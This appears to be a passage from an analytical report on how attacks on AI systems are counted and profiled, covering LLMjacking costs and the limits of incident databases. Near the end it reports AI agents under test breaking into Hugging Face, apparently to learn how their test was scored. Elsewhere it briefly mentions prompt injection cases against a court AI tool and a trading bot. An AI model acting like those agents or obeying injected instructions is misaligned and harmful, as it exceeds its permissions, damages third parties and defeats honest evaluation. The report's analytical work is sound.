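MeetingTV sued Koi and alleges that an AI system invented the link. Axios found no direct evidence of this in the court filings. Koi argues that its research is protected speech, that it never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker, and that others may have blocked the company for their own reasons, including complaints about its service and a separate finding by the security firm Proofpoint. Whatever caused the mistake, if a dozen blocklists all copied Koi, it would look to an outsider as if each firm had reached the same conclusion independently.

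### What does a damage figure measure?

Reports of LLMjacking usually give the damage as a bill, such as the nearly $1 million charged to one company whose key supplied Jet Night. The bill shows the list price of what the thief used, which can be very different from what anyone lost. For example, the computing may cost the provider much less than the list price, but providers don't usually reveal their costs.

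| What happens to the bill | Customer | Provider | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer pays all of it | Loses $100,000 | Gains $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The provider cancels half | Loses $50,000 | Gains $10,000 | $40,000 |
| The provider cancels all of it | Loses nothing | Loses $40,000 | $40,000 |

A refund moves the loss from the customer to the provider without changing the total. Adding the customer's $100,000 bill to the provider's $100,000 refund would give $200,000 of damage, five times the real amount in this example. The combined loss would be smaller if the provider's machines would otherwise have been idle, and could approach the full price if they were so busy that the thief crowded out paying customers. Staff time and any interruption to the victim's own service add to the loss.

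A profile should therefore give the amount billed, the date of that figure and who finally paid. Information about who paid is often missing, partly because news coverage tends to appear while the customer and the provider are still arguing.

Money is an even worse measure of what Storm-2139's users allegedly did. A picture costs a few cents to generate, however much it harms the person it depicts. If we ranked attackers by the bills they caused, people who made intimate images without the subject's consent would rank far below a thief who ran a coding assistant all weekend on a stolen key. It would be more useful to record how many people the images depict, how far the images spread and whether the victims got them removed.

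Severity ratings avoid putting a price on such harm, but people disagree about them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that readers shouldn't rely much on one reviewer's severity score. Incomplete incident reports probably caused some of the disagreement, and a better rating scale wouldn't fix that.

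### What do the incident databases count?

Three public collections are the obvious places to look for the number of attacks on AI systems. None of them gives it.

| Collection | What it records | What it leaves out | Total | Malicious cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reported harms and near misses involving AI, which editors select | Cases that nobody reported or the editors haven't reached | 1,618 incident numbers by July 2026 | 283 in an automatic, apparently partial classification |
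| OECD monitor | News events that harmed someone or plausibly could, which language models select | Anything not in the news, and the attacker's motive | About 18,935 in November 2026 | No separate figure in the headline total |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies that illustrate methods of attack | How often each method occurs | 57, according to the training organisation EC-Council | Total combines real attacks and exercises |

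The AI Incident Database files 283 cases under "Malicious Actors & Misuse". The four categories at the top of its list contain only 872 incidents in total, so many of the database's incidents have probably not been classified yet. The category also includes people who use AI to harm others, not just those who attack AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the same incidents. It shows that most of those involving malicious actors in recent years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and few were cyberattacks.

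The newest entries are just as mixed. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 additions from May to July 2026, 11 of them grouped under AI agents and cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, at least three of the 11 were attacks on an AI system. Someone hid instructions for a court's AI tool in a Brazilian legal petition, someone else used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens, and Meta's support chatbot reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts. At least three others used AI to attack someone else, and at least three were accidents or mistakes.

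Atherton warns readers not to infer how often something happens from the size of a group. The batch contains many incidents from Kosovo, for example, because he had searched the local news there. The database can also repeat a disputed claim. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* calls Koi's report on MeetingTV "AI-assisted", although whether AI produced the error is one of the points the two companies are disputing in court.

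The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because it is automated and has a broader scope. Its recent entries include job cuts at the airline Qantas, Norway's limits on new data centres and Claude's accidental deletion of a law professor's lecture notes. It can also group many attacks into a single incident, as in *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, which covers a whole Google report about different attackers.

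The monitor's method makes the problem of repeated reports worse. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that models label each news article about an event, and the event takes the most common label. Several rewrites of one press release can therefore determine the label even when a more careful article differs. The system also collects articles for only four days after an event, and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. This works better for a train crash than for a hack, where arrests and corrections may come months later. The OECD says that it does not verify the news reports and that they cover only a subset of incidents.

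ATLAS is the most useful of the three for learning how attacks work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 33 case studies, and EC-Council later counted 57. MITRE wrote more case studies in between, but that is only loosely related to how many attacks took place. EC-Council calls all 57 "real-world", though ATLAS also includes exercises in which researchers attacked a system to test it. But MITRE labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A company deciding what to defend against first could reasonably start with the realized techniques.

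News coverage affects the trends in recorded incidents as well as the totals. A rise may only mean that reporters are covering such incidents more, just as a rise in recorded cases of a disease may only mean that doctors have begun testing for it. Simon Mylius, whose work produced the automatic classification of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that he was helping to develop a way to interpret incident data using methods from disease surveillance.

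### Can software be a threat actor?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. This was a real intrusion without a threat actor, because the earlier definition excludes software and OpenAI, as far as anyone knows, did not intend the attack. The AI Incident Database lists AI agents as a separate entity, and its cases include Claude models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests. Listing agents separately makes such cases easier to find, but a profile that named only the software would leave out the company that built it, ran it and could have stopped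 it. A better profile would name OpenAI as the operator and record its purpose, measuring the agents' abilities, separately from the goal the agents seemed to pursue. That goal needs its own confidence rating because it is inferred from the agents' messages and actions. The motive field should stay empty, because STIX's list of motives, such as revenge and personal gain, was written for people.
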